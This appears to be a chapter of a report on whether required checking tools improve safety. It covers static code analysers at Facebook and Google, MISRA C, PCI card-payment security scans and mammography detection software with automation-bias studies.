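Facebook got very different results from the same analyser, Infer, by changing how it was used. Engineers first ran it every night over the entire codebase of the company's Android app, looked through the results, and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought best placed to fix them. Almost none of the developers acted on these issues, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The team then had Infer comment on each new change during code review, and developers fixed more than 70% of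 the issues it reported.

The developers gave two reasons. A report from the overnight list interrupted their work and made them recall other code, whereas during review they were already thinking about the code in question. The overnight report might also reach someone who had never worked on that code, and whoever wrote it might have left the company.

Part of the jump probably has another cause, because the two sets of reports covered different code. The overnight list covered the whole app, including code that had run for years without obvious trouble, while the review comments covered only new changes. Google's developers judged 74% of the issues flagged as they compiled new code to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in checked-in code, because testing and review had already removed many of the important ones. So the figures from Facebook don't isolate the effect of timing,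 though a rise from almost nothing to 70% is too large to dismiss.

Facebook made a different trade-off for security, tolerating more false alarms because a missed vulnerability could expose users' data. Zoncolan, which analyses the code of Facebook's website, tracks untrusted data in much the same way as the example above. It sends only its most reliable reports straight to ordinary developers. A security engineer on duty checks less certain ones, and the rest go on a list for specialists. Zoncolan accounted for 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook detected, more than either manual security reviews or rewards for outsiders who reported bugs. The engineers knew of only about 11 vulnerabilities that it had missed, but they counted only the kinds that Zoncolan was built to find, and only those that somebody had noticed.

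### Rules that ask only whether the tool ran

Facebook's overnight run and its later use of static analysis in code review would both have satisfied a rule that only required firms to use static analysis. An inspector who checked that the tool had run on all the code might even have preferred the overnight run, which covered more code.

The share of faults that a tool removes is its detection rate multiplied by the share of its correct reports that somebody fixes. If a tool detects half of the faults and developers fix 70% of those, it removes 35% of the total. At Google's fix-it week, engineers fixed just under 7% of all warnings. If they fixed real faults at the same rate, a tool that detected half of the faults would remove about 3.4% of the total.

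Firms can also have a policy without enforcing it. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* cites a finding by Vassallo and colleagues that 66% of developers had explicit policies on static analysis, but only 37% enforced its use in their projects. Developers can quietly switch off some of a tool's checks, too. One developer interviewed by Johnson and colleagues was reluctant to switch off a type of warning in case he forgot to switch it back on. If developers repeatedly forget, after a few years the tool might still run every night with half of its checks off.

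*Static Analysis Deployment Pitfalls* (2022), a practitioner's guide, warns that developers and tool maintainers naturally want a clear process and a tool that runs smoothly. Finding bugs is messier, because someone has to keep changing the settings in response to what the tool finds. The guide therefore gives the final say on these decisions to the people responsible for software quality. A regulator's inspection could easily push teams back toward a clear process, because that is much easier to audit.

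Requiring firms to report what share of confirmed faults they fixed, and how long it took, would be an improvement, but on its own it would reward firms for choosing tools that report fewer faults. In the example of 1,000 copies, a firm that configured its analyser to report only the 4 certain faults could fix them all and score 100%, with 6 faults still in the program. A firm that asked for all 100 reports, confirmed the 10 faults among them and fixed 8 would score only 80%, although its software would be safer. To tell the two firms apart, the regulator also needs a list of the checks each has disabled and a measure of how many known faults each firm's configuration detects.

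### How many real vulnerabilities the tools find

Researchers, rather than regulators, have made such measurements. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022), Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner ran five free analysers and one commercial one on C programs containing 192 known vulnerabilities. The programs totalled 1.15 million lines and came from well-known projects such as OpenSSL and the video tool FFmpeg.

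The results depend heavily on what counts as detecting a vulnerability. The best tool found 53% of vulnerabilities if any warning in an affected function is enough, but 20% if the tool has to warn in every affected function and name the right class of fault. That tool was the commercial one, which the researchers kept anonymous to protect the company, so nobody can use the study to decide which product to buy. But the best combinations of free tools found at least as many vulnerabilities, which matters for a small firm that has to comply with a rule.

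Running several tools together finds more vulnerabilities. The best combination found 70% of them on the loosest definition and 31% on the strictest, gains of 17 and 11 percentage points. (The paper's summary gives the gain as 21 to 34 percentage points, but those figures are the number of extra vulnerabilities.) The combination also flagged another 15% of all functions, or roughly 8,300, to find at most 34 more vulnerabilities, which is about 240 extra functions for each one. If checking a function takes five minutes, each extra vulnerability takes 20 hours of reading to find. That is well worth it for an infusion pump but probably too much for a mobile game.

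The simple tools did surprisingly well. Flawfinder, which searches the text for risky patterns, found about as many vulnerabilities as the more sophisticated CodeQL under the two definitions that require a warning in only one affected function, and it flagged fewer functions. The comparison puts CodeQL at a disadvantage, because Lipp and colleagues gave it zero for one set of programs, containing 59 of the 192 vulnerabilities, after it had produced no results in more than two weeks. A firm that needs results before a release might well score it the same way.

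Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, tested five free tools for use in code review, the stage where Google and Facebook found such tools most useful. They used 815 code changes, rather than complete programs, from 92 C and C++ projects. Each change had contributed to a vulnerability. The best single tool, again Flawfinder, gave a warning somewhere in a vulnerable function for 52% of the changes. Combining the warnings from all five tools raised this to 78%.

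However, a warning in the right function may be about something else. The researchers examined 400 of these warnings by hand and found that only 7% concerned both the right line and the actual vulnerability, while 17% were partly relevant and 76% were irrelevant. CodeQL warned in a vulnerable function for 46% of the changes, but gave the right general type of fault for only 11%. A developer who investigated an unrelated warning and found it harmless would leave the vulnerability in place, yet it would still count as detected in the study, so the 52% and 78% are best read as upper limits.

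Irrelevant warnings can still be useful if they lead someone to read the right function. Charoenwet and colleagues calculated how many vulnerable functions reviewers would reach if they had time for only a quarter of the changed code. Starting with the functions that had the most warnings per line, using the best tool for this purpose, raised the share reached by 5.6% relative to reading from top to bottom. Flawfinder had the highest detection rate, but it warned about so much that sorting by its number of warnings reduced the share by 8.6%, making it one of the worst tools for deciding what to read first. No real reviewers took part, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller.

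Some of the missed vulnerabilities were simple. One was a loop without a length check, similar to the example at the start of this section. None of the five tools warned about it, because the code departed slightly from the pattern their rules describe. Another involved insecure connections. CodeQL's rules for this kind of fault covered OpenSSL functions, but the program used the Windows equivalents. So a tool can officially support a type of vulnerability and still miss an ordinary case of it, and a regulator can't learn much from a vendor's list of supported types.

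The results for Java were worse. In *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested seven free or open-source tools. They measured a detection rate of 12.7% on real vulnerabilities, and all seven tools together missed 70.9%. As the table shows, the studies used different tests for success, so nobody should rank programming languages on these figures.

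| Study | Real faults tested | What counted as detection | Single tool | Tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipp and colleagues | 192 vulnerabilities in C programs | Any warning in an affected function | 53% | 70% |
| Lipp and colleagues | The same 192 | Right class of fault, in every affected function | 20% | 31% |
| Li and colleagues | 165 vulnerabilities in Java programs | Right type of fault | 12.7% | 29.1% |
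| Charoenwet and colleagues | 815 changes to C and C++ programs | Any warning in a vulnerable function | 52% | 78% |

Vendors can advertise much higher figures by using artificial faults. Infer found an average of 79% across four categories in a standard collection of them. People or programs often create such faults by altering a single instruction, so they are easier to find than most real ones. However, *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024) found no significant difference between artificial and real vulnerabilities, because most of the faults in both sets involved recognisable misuse of particular Android functions. In a security-focused exercise that ran from 2018 to 2023, NIST (2023) found that the tools' effectiveness varied widely with the code, the class of bug and its complexity. A single detection rate is therefore of little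 use to a regulator unless it comes from code similar to the code the rule covers.

All these studies may underestimate the tools, because they use vulnerabilities found in real projects after whatever checks the projects already made. If developers ran a static analyser while writing the code and fixed the faults it found, those faults never became known vulnerabilities, so the studies could not count them. The studies measure fairly well what the tools would add to existing practice, but they are less informative about the benefit to a firm that has never used one.

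For a firm that already checks its code, a clean report is weak evidence. By the formula in the first section, a clean report from a tool with the 12.7% detection rate from the Java study lowers a 30% chance of a critical fault only to about 27%, even if the tool never raises a false alarm. In more recent work cited in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Wadhwa and colleagues checked code by hand and found that insecure samples often passed both CodeQL and Bandit, another popular analyser. Language models can find some faults that fit no existing rule, and a later section compares them with static analysers.

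### MISRA C and required coding rules

Regulators and customers can also require developers to avoid risky constructions in their code. The best-known example is MISRA C, a set of rules for C programs that a British motor-industry group first published in 1998. Engineers now use it for many kinds of safety-critical software, and contracts often require it. Static analysers check most of the rules automatically, so a firm can count its violations and aim for zero.

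Some of these rules would have prevented serious faults. In 2014 a bug known as "goto fail" caused a widely used implementation of SSL, which secures connections to websites, to accept invalid certificates. A programmer had duplicated a line after an `if` statement that had no braces around its instructions, and the second copy made the program skip an important check every time. Sadowski and colleagues note that Google's style checker, which looks for missing braces, would have caught the bug. MISRA C also requires the braces.

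In studies published in 2008 and 2009, Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen compared violations of MISRA C rules in industrial software with the places where developers later fixed faults. Only a few of the rules were useful predictors of where the faults were. A developer who corrected every violation of the other rules would mostly be changing code that worked.

Boogerd and Moonen also pointed out that any change to a program can introduce a new fault. Suppose a program compares a total with a limit of 50,000, and the two numbers have different types. The comparison works but breaks a rule against mixing types. A programmer fixes the violation by converting the total to the limit's type, which can only hold numbers up to 65,535. A total of 70,000 now wraps round to 4,464, so the program accepts it.

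If a share *q* of violations are real faults, and each correction has a chance *e* of creating a new fault, correcting *N* violations removes *Nq* faults and adds about *Ne*. The corrections improve the program only if *q* is greater than *e*. With 1,000 violations, of which 5 are real faults, and a 2% chance that each correction creates a fault, the firm removes 5 faults and adds about 20. Testing would catch some of the 20, but it might also have caught some of the 5.

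This is a strong argument against forcing old code to comply with every rule. It has much less force for new code, since a programmer who follows the rules from the start has nothing to change later. Developers can also make old code comply more safely. When Google adds a new check to its Java compiler, it automatically generates corrections for existing code, tests them, and sends them to the code's owners for approval before the check starts to block new violations. Of the developers who received such corrections, 57% were happy to have them and 2% responded negatively.

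The studies may also underestimate the value of MISRA C. If every developer on a project obeys a rule, there are no violations to study, so the studies miss the faults the rule prevented. Some rules may be worth having because they make code easier for people and analysers to understand, even if breaking them seldom causes a fault directly. And a rule that prevents one disaster in 20 years would hardly show up in the fault records of two projects. These are reasonable grounds for keeping a rule for new code, but they don't justify a target of zero violations in a program that has run safely for a decade. MISRA C itself allows documented exceptions, and a regulator should be willing to accept them.

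The evidence is better for static analysis as a way to look for faults in safety-critical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has used it to examine the software of infusion pumps, machines that deliver drugs and fluids into patients' bodies. The FDA's own specialists ran the analysis and had good reason to follow up the warnings. A manufacturer that runs the tool only because it has to, shortly before a deadline, may treat the same warnings very differently. The FDA's work therefore supports the use of static analysis by people who want to find faults, but it does not show that requiring it would make pumps safer. In aviation, firms need formal approval for a tool before its output can replace other checks, an approach that a later section examines.

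### Whether recommended practices go with fewer vulnerabilities

Ideally, a regulator would compare firms that follow recommended security practices with firms that don't, and count the vulnerabilities in each group. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2023), Nusrat Zahan and colleagues attempted a similar comparison for open-source packages, the ready-made components that programmers build into their own software. They used an automated scorecard to rate each package on practices such as code review and having a published security policy, then compared the ratings with the number of vulnerabilities outsiders had reported.

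Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Some practices predicted the number of vulnerabilities better than others, but all the scores together explained little of the difference in that number between packages.

The count includes only vulnerabilities that someone found and reported, and people look much harder at some packages than at others, so a higher count doesn't show that code review causes vulnerabilities. Suppose researchers find and report 10 of the 20 vulnerabilities in a popular package but only 2 of the 40 in an obscure one. The popular package has half as many vulnerabilities but five times as many reports. It is also more likely to have several maintainers who review each other's work and a security policy that tells people where to send reports, both of which would raise its score.

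Cause and effect can also run the other way. The maintainers of a package with an embarrassing series of vulnerabilities may respond by adopting every recommended practice, and a later comparison would then show a high score alongside many past vulnerability reports. Larger programs also tend to have more vulnerabilities and more maintainers. Researchers can adjust for size and popularity, but not easily for how hard attackers and security researchers have searched for flaws.

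The scorecard has the same limitation as the rules discussed above, because it mostly records whether a practice exists. A project where reviewers approve every change within a minute may score as well as one where they read the code. So the result is weak evidence against the practices, and a favorable result would also have been weak evidence.

A regulator that introduces a requirement in stages is much better placed to measure its effect. It could choose at random which firms must comply first, then have the same outside testers spend the same number of hours on software from each group. Popular software and software with past problems would then be about equally common in both groups, and both would be tested equally hard. The method would be expensive, but the result would include the effects of any reviewers becoming less careful and any warnings going unread.

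## Required security scans for card payments

The payment card industry has long required merchants to use security scanning tools, and researchers have measured what some of these tools miss. According to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa formed the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to manage the industry's security standards. Its Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The card companies enforce the standard through the banks that handle merchants' card payments. It is not US federal law, though some state laws refer to it.

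Requirement 11.3.2 covers external scans, in which a program sends requests to a merchant's servers over the internet to look for signs of vulnerabilities. A merchant must pass a scan by a Council-approved vendor at least every three months. Version 4 of the standard lets firms meet some requirements with their own methods, but WithPCI's *11.3.2 External vulnerability scans are performed*, a copy of the text, shows that this requirement is excluded. This makes it a full tool requirement, unlike the 2026 instructions on AI.

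### Who approves the scanners and who pays for them

The PCI Security Standards Council approves the scanning vendors. Its *Qualification Requirements For Approved Scanning Vendors (ASV)* (2017) requires an independent laboratory to test each vendor's scanner every year, at the vendor's expense. A vendor may not scan companies it has invested in or offer gifts to win customers. If a vendor fails the annual test and does not pass by 90 days after its renewal date, the Council removes it from the list of approved vendors.

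The merchant chooses the vendor and pays for the scans. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024), a guide for merchants, suggests contacting several vendors and picking a suitable one. A scan passes if its report lists no vulnerabilities ranked medium or high. A merchant that fails fixes the problems and repeats the scan until it passes, then sends the result to its bank as part of the evidence it needs to keep taking cards.

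Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit. Those with fewer than a million generally need only the scans and a questionnaire they fill in themselves.

### A shop with 35 planted faults

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how well passing a scan shows that a site is secure. They built an online shop from OpenCart, free software that real merchants use, and planted 35 security faults in it. Six of these, such as storing the security codes from customers' cards, can't be seen from outside the site. The scanners are meant to cover the other 29, and a merchant must fix 26 of those to comply.

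The researchers then ordered scans as an ordinary customer would. They had the shop scanned with every fault in place, fixed only what the scan required, and had it scanned again to get it certified. The faults that remained were those the scanner had missed or had found but not required them to fix. They tested six scanners, four from approved vendors and two from companies that sold PCI scans but were not on the Council's list.

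| Scanner | Approved | Price per year | Faults found (of 29) | Found, but no repair demanded | Left in the certified shop | Mandatory repairs among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 7 | 18 | 16 |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 7 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 4 | 25 | 22 |

(The paper treats a firewall test inconsistently, so some of the totals for faults left in the shop may be one too low.)

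Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's infrastructure. A merchant who used both to get a second opinion would have paid two very different prices for the same scan.

All six certified the shop while it still had serious faults. In every certified version, both login pages were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the shop's database runs them. On the administrators' page, this could let an attacker log in without a password. The shop also accepted logins over unencrypted connections.

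A pass gives the bank better evidence against some faults than others. No scanner certified the shop while it still accepted direct logins to the database without a password, so a pass is good evidence against that fault. But every scanner except Scanner 2 certified the shop while anyone could still get into the database without a password through phpMyAdmin, a web tool for managing it. Scanner 2 also found two of the eight faults in the shop's own web application, and the other scanners found none. If a scanner really never detects such faults, a 30% chance that a shop has one is still 30% after a pass.

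Eight faults are too few to establish a detection rate of zero. The researchers also tested only four of the 97 vendors the Council had approved by April 2019, and they used a single shop. They planted one example of most kinds of fault, so the scanners might have found another SQL injection on an easier page. They left out five kinds of fault that scanners must check for, including malware. A bank therefore can't use the figures to estimate how many faults the average scanner misses. But the experiment does show that approved vendors were certifying shops with faults that should have made them fail.

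### What the live sites had wrong

The researchers also checked 1,203 real sites that took card payments, drawn from ten categories of popular site and from the top and bottom of a list of the million most visited. To avoid disrupting the sites, they wrote a scanner that looked for only 17 of the 29 faults. On 86% of the sites, it reported at least one fault whose repair was mandatory.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because the most common of these faults, found on 760 sites, was loading a script from elsewhere without checking that nobody had tampered with it. A malicious script can steal card numbers, but an attacker would first have to tamper with the script. Still, 43% of the sites needed two or more mandatory repairs, so at least that many had some other fault. The scanner could connect to 169 sites without encryption, and 59 sites exposed their database to the internet.

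Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, since banks are supposed to insist on one. That is doubtful because, until version 4 of the standard, merchants that sent customers to another company's payment page could use a shorter questionnaire that did not include the scans. Some of the 1,203 sites had probably never needed a scan, and some banks may not have read the reports they received. The survey is therefore better evidence about the security of shopping sites than about the scanners.

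### Lenient scanners and weak scanners

People in the security industry suspected early on that the arrangement rewarded leniency. *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007) reported complaints that some merchants wanted certification as cheaply and easily as possible. Jeremiah Grossman, a security executive, said, "The entire system seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities."

A bank accepts a pass from any approved vendor, so a merchant gets the same permission from a lenient scanner as from a strict one. A strict scanner leads to more repairs, some of them unnecessary. Scanner 2, for example, wrongly reported the shop's handling of different currencies as an SQL injection vulnerability, and the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a vendor may therefore earn more by being less strict.

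A merchant gains something from a stricter scanner, since a breach is expensive and the card companies may fine a merchant that is found not to have complied. But other people bear much of the cost of a breach. Suppose a stricter scanner costs a shop an extra $2,000 a year in fees and repairs, and cuts its yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 1%. If a breach would cost the shop $100,000 and cost its customers and their banks $300,000, the stricter scanner prevents $4,000 of expected losses a year. Only $1,000 of that is the shop's, so the shop is better off with the lenient scanner.

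Even a conscientious merchant would struggle to find the strictest scanner. Approval shows only that a vendor has met the Council's requirements, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendors*. Some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish test results, so the researchers identified the scanners only by number. Price is a poor guide, since the most expensive scanner left more faults in the shop than the one that cost $250.

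Most of the serious faults left after certification remained because the scanners had missed them. In the other cases, the scanners were lenient, certifying the shop despite reporting a mandatory repair. Scanners 1 and 4 had reported five of the 16 mandatory repairs left after their certification, Scanner 5 one of its 13, and Scanner 2 none of its seven.

The lenient decisions were bad, though. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet. This is an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a repair.

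The approved scanners also appear to have actively tested for faults. Each sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, a volume the researchers attribute to searches for SQL injection and similar faults. The researchers then tested four general website scanners on seven faults that the approved scanners had missed. These general scanners issue no certificates, so their makers are not selling passes. The two commercial products found none of the faults, and the two free ones found one each.

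If banks rather than merchants chose the scanning vendors, the vendors would have less reason to overlook an open database, but their scanners would still miss the SQL injection. Letting merchants choose could also weaken detection over several years, because a vendor whose customers only want a pass has little reason to pay for better technology. A single round of tests can't show how large that effect is.

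One of the Council's controls may strengthen vendors' incentive to be lenient. To renew its approval, a vendor needs satisfactory feedback from its customers, the merchants it scans. The Council told the researchers that it routinely warns or removes vendors based on this feedback. This should catch unreliable or rude vendors, but a merchant is unlikely to complain that it passed too easily.

### Whether merchants would be worse off without the scans

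The PCI Security Standards Council has never presented the scan as a complete test. Its FAQ entry *I have had an external vulnerability scan completed by an ASV* explains that a scan report doesn't indicate that any other requirement is in place. The standard has 12 main requirements, including ones on access to data and staff policies. The guide for merchants compares a scan to trying a doorknob and a penetration test to picking the lock.

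This is a fair defence for large merchants, which have auditors on site, but small merchants are assessed mostly on their own answers to the questionnaire. Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could verify 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version for merchants. For the rest, the bank largely has to trust the merchant, so the scan is the main independent check on most small shops, whatever the Council intended.

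A better defence is that even a mediocre scan removes faults. At least ten of the shop's 29 faults were fixed before any approved scanner certified it. Those repairs would make a merchant that had never tested anything safer, at least from attackers who look for easy targets such as server folders that anyone can browse, but an attacker who tried SQL injection on the login page would still get in.

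There is little evidence from breaches about how much the scans achieve. In 2013 the American retailer Target lost the details of 40 million payment cards although it had been marked as compliant. The weaknesses were inside its own network, which an external scan doesn't check. Rahaman and colleagues add that many other breached merchants were known to be compliant.

Such cases prove that a compliant firm can be breached, but they don't show whether compliance lowers the risk. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 merchants are compliant, and criminals breach 50 compliant merchants and 50 others. Half the victims are compliant, yet the breach rate is about 0.6% among compliant merchants and 5% among the rest. Even then, the compliant merchants might have been more careful to begin with. Rahaman and colleagues don't give breach rates for the two groups.

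The Council added scans to the shorter questionnaire because criminals were breaching merchants that outsource their payment pages "at alarming rates". That questionnaire hadn't required those merchants to have scans, which fits the view that untested merchants are worse off. But the Council's guide doesn't compare them with similar merchants that were scanned, so it can't show that scans would have prevented the breaches.

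### Changes to the standard and the vendor tests by 2026

Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, was still the current standard when the PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on it in the summer of 2026. Besides extending to merchants that outsource payments, version 4 requires firms to log in to their own systems when they run internal scans, a rule that became compulsory after March 2025. According to the Council's slides, a scan without a login "hides many vulnerabilities" because it can't check settings, installed software or permissions. The change directly addresses weak detection, though the external scan still examines systems only from the outside.

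The standard still allows up to three months between external scans. The Council's own guide for merchants cites an estimate that in 2023, attackers exploited 25% of high-risk vulnerabilities on the day they were disclosed and another 50% within 19 days. A merchant that scans only as often as required could pass a scan the day before a vulnerability is disclosed and not scan again until long after attacks began. The Council recommends more frequent scans but doesn't require them.

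The Council gave the researchers' paper to the companies that run its laboratory tests, and said it was constantly changing those tests to try to stop vendors from gaming them. It matters a good deal whether the revised tests are harder, because the vendors tested in 2019 had already been through the Council's approval process. The Council still re-approves vendors every year, and its public list now marks those that have broken the rules as "In Remediation". A later section examines planted faults as a way of approving tools.

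Vendors still sell their services to the merchants they assess. Tenable (2026), an approved vendor, offers one licence that includes up to 12 attestations a year and another with no limit. Merchants also look for ways to reduce their other obligations. According to GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria*, many merchants and auditors relied on one of the Council's published answers to cut the number of requirements they assessed, until the Council revised it on 31 August 2026.

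In October 2026 the Council also published guidance on AI in payment systems. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the guidance calls for a person to approve what AI agents do with cardholder data and covers defences against AI-assisted attacks.

Someone would have to test the scanners again to find out whether they have improved since 2019. The Council or a large bank could easily afford it. The researchers spent $1,198 on scans, with the help of two free trials, and published the code for their shop.

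## Mammography software and automation bias

Breast screening has some of the best records of what happens when a checking tool becomes routine. A radiologist studies a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recalls the patient for more tests if anything looks suspicious. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of the same image for the radiologist to look at again. If both miss a cancer, the cancer often causes symptoms later and a registry records the diagnosis, so researchers can count many of the missed cancers, unlike the missed faults in a program.

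### How Medicare's payments spread the software

The FDA approved CAD for mammograms in 1998. Clinics did not have to use it, but from April 2001 Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, paid them extra if they did. *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), a memo from the Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, sets out Congress's terms. The payment limit for a screening mammogram, $69.23, rose by $15 if the clinic converted the film to a digital image and analysed it for abnormalities.

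The extra money was more than a fifth of the ordinary limit, and clinics were complaining that they lost money on mammography, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. Use of CAD grew quickly. Health Imaging's *AIM* reports that radiologists read 4.8% of older Medicare patients' screening mammograms with CAD in 2001 and 26.9% in 2003. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that the share in the Medicare population had reached 74% by 2008. By 2016, more than 92% of American imaging facilities used CAD.

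Manufacturers had lobbied Congress for the payment, and members may have feared seeming to deny women an advance in cancer screening. Congress had also abolished its office for assessing technology in 1995, so it had no independent body to judge the evidence.

The evidence was limited because early studies mostly measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms, which doesn't show whether radiologists find more cancers when they use it. In other early studies, a radiologist recorded a decision, looked at the marks and then recorded a second decision. That design counts the extra cancers radiologists find after seeing the marks. But if they look less carefully the first time because they know the software comes next, their first decisions understate how well they would read without it, and the study can miss that loss.

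Medicare paid for CAD but didn't require it, so this history can't show how people behave when a regulator requires a tool. But the payment shared a weakness with many tool requirements, because clinics earned it by running the software, whether or not anyone found more cancers.

### Results in ordinary clinics

The first large study of CAD in everyday American practice appeared in 2007, six years after the payments began. Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 centres, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. After those seven adopted it, the share of women they recalled rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. Biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 barely changed.

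*Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a press release from the US National Institutes of Health, gives the researchers' estimate that each extra cancer found with CAD came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. This estimate may overstate CAD's benefit, since chance could explain the whole increase in detection. Only 156 women developed cancer within a year of a mammogram read with CAD, too few to measure a small benefit.

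Lehman and colleagues used far more data, comparing 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. They found no improvement with CAD on any measure.

| | Fenton's seven centres, before CAD | The same centres, after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
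| Women without cancer recalled | 9.8% | 12.8% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Chance could explain the differences in detection rate in both studies. The rise in false alarms at Fenton's centres was too large to be explained by chance, but it had disappeared in the later data. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis that falls between the two studies and covers 1.6 million mammograms up to 2006. At centres that adopted CAD, recalls rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%, and the detection rate did not change.

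The software may have improved, and digital images had replaced film. Radiologists may also have learned to dismiss the marks. Fenton's team estimated that a radiologist had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. Recalling a patient for each mark would mean recalling nearly everyone. A radiologist who dismisses almost all the marks avoids the false alarms but also loses most of the benefit, much like the programmers who stopped reading FindBugs warnings.

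The most worrying result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD) and some without. They detected 89.6% of cancers without CAD and 83.3% with it, so the share they missed rose from about 10% to 17%. Lehman and colleagues urge caution, since this was a subgroup and clinics may have used CAD on harder cases. But because the same radiologists read both ways, the difference can't be explained by worse radiologists choosing to use CAD.

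Some evidence was more favorable. An editorial described in Health Imaging pooled earlier studies and estimated that CAD would find 50 more cancers among 100,000 women, but would also cause 1,190 false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. Many patients would accept that tradeoff. Lehman and colleagues also found that radiologists using CAD detected more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may or may not become dangerous, but did not detect more invasive cancers.

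According to UCLA Health, Medicare stopped paying for CAD in 2018. By then the software was costing Americans more than $400 million a year. The payments ended three years after the first convincing null result and 17 years after they began.

### Experiments with missing and wrong advice

Clinic records can suggest automation bias (over-reliance on a tool) but seldom prove it. An experimenter can control what the software marks and then see how people respond.

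*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a study in which 20 film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms, half of which contained cancer, and decided whom to recall. These readers could see the CAD software's marks, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. Another 19 readers then examined the same cases without the marks. The readers with CAD detected a significantly smaller share of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

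A radiologist may take an unmarked area as evidence that nothing is there. This is reasonable up to a point, but it shouldn't replace the radiologist's own search. Another experiment, which Lehman and colleagues cite, also found that radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked.

The experiment by Alberdi and colleagues has two weaknesses. Different people read the films with and without CAD, so some of the gap could reflect differences in their ability. And real software gets far fewer than half of cancers wrong, so the overall loss would be smaller in a clinic. Neither weakness is a good explanation for why the gap was widest where the software failed.

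Modern systems often suggest a conclusion, which gives people more to defer to than a mark does. In 2023 Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

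| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong, so a firm can't solve the problem just by giving the job to a senior person.

The harm from automation bias depends on how often the tool errs. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when the suggestion was wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, those errors lower overall accuracy by 18 points. At 2%, they lower it by 1.2 points, and a tool that good would probably help more than it hurt. But people may check a tool less when it is nearly always right, which would increase the loss from each error.

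Results vary with the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% when they worked alone. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without AI. With only three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, but it suggests they can resist a false alarm on a task they know well.

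People can also judge a case correctly and still follow bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had placed in the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's treatment plan to match the AI estimate. An auditor who looked only at the trainees' ratings would have concluded that their oversight was working.

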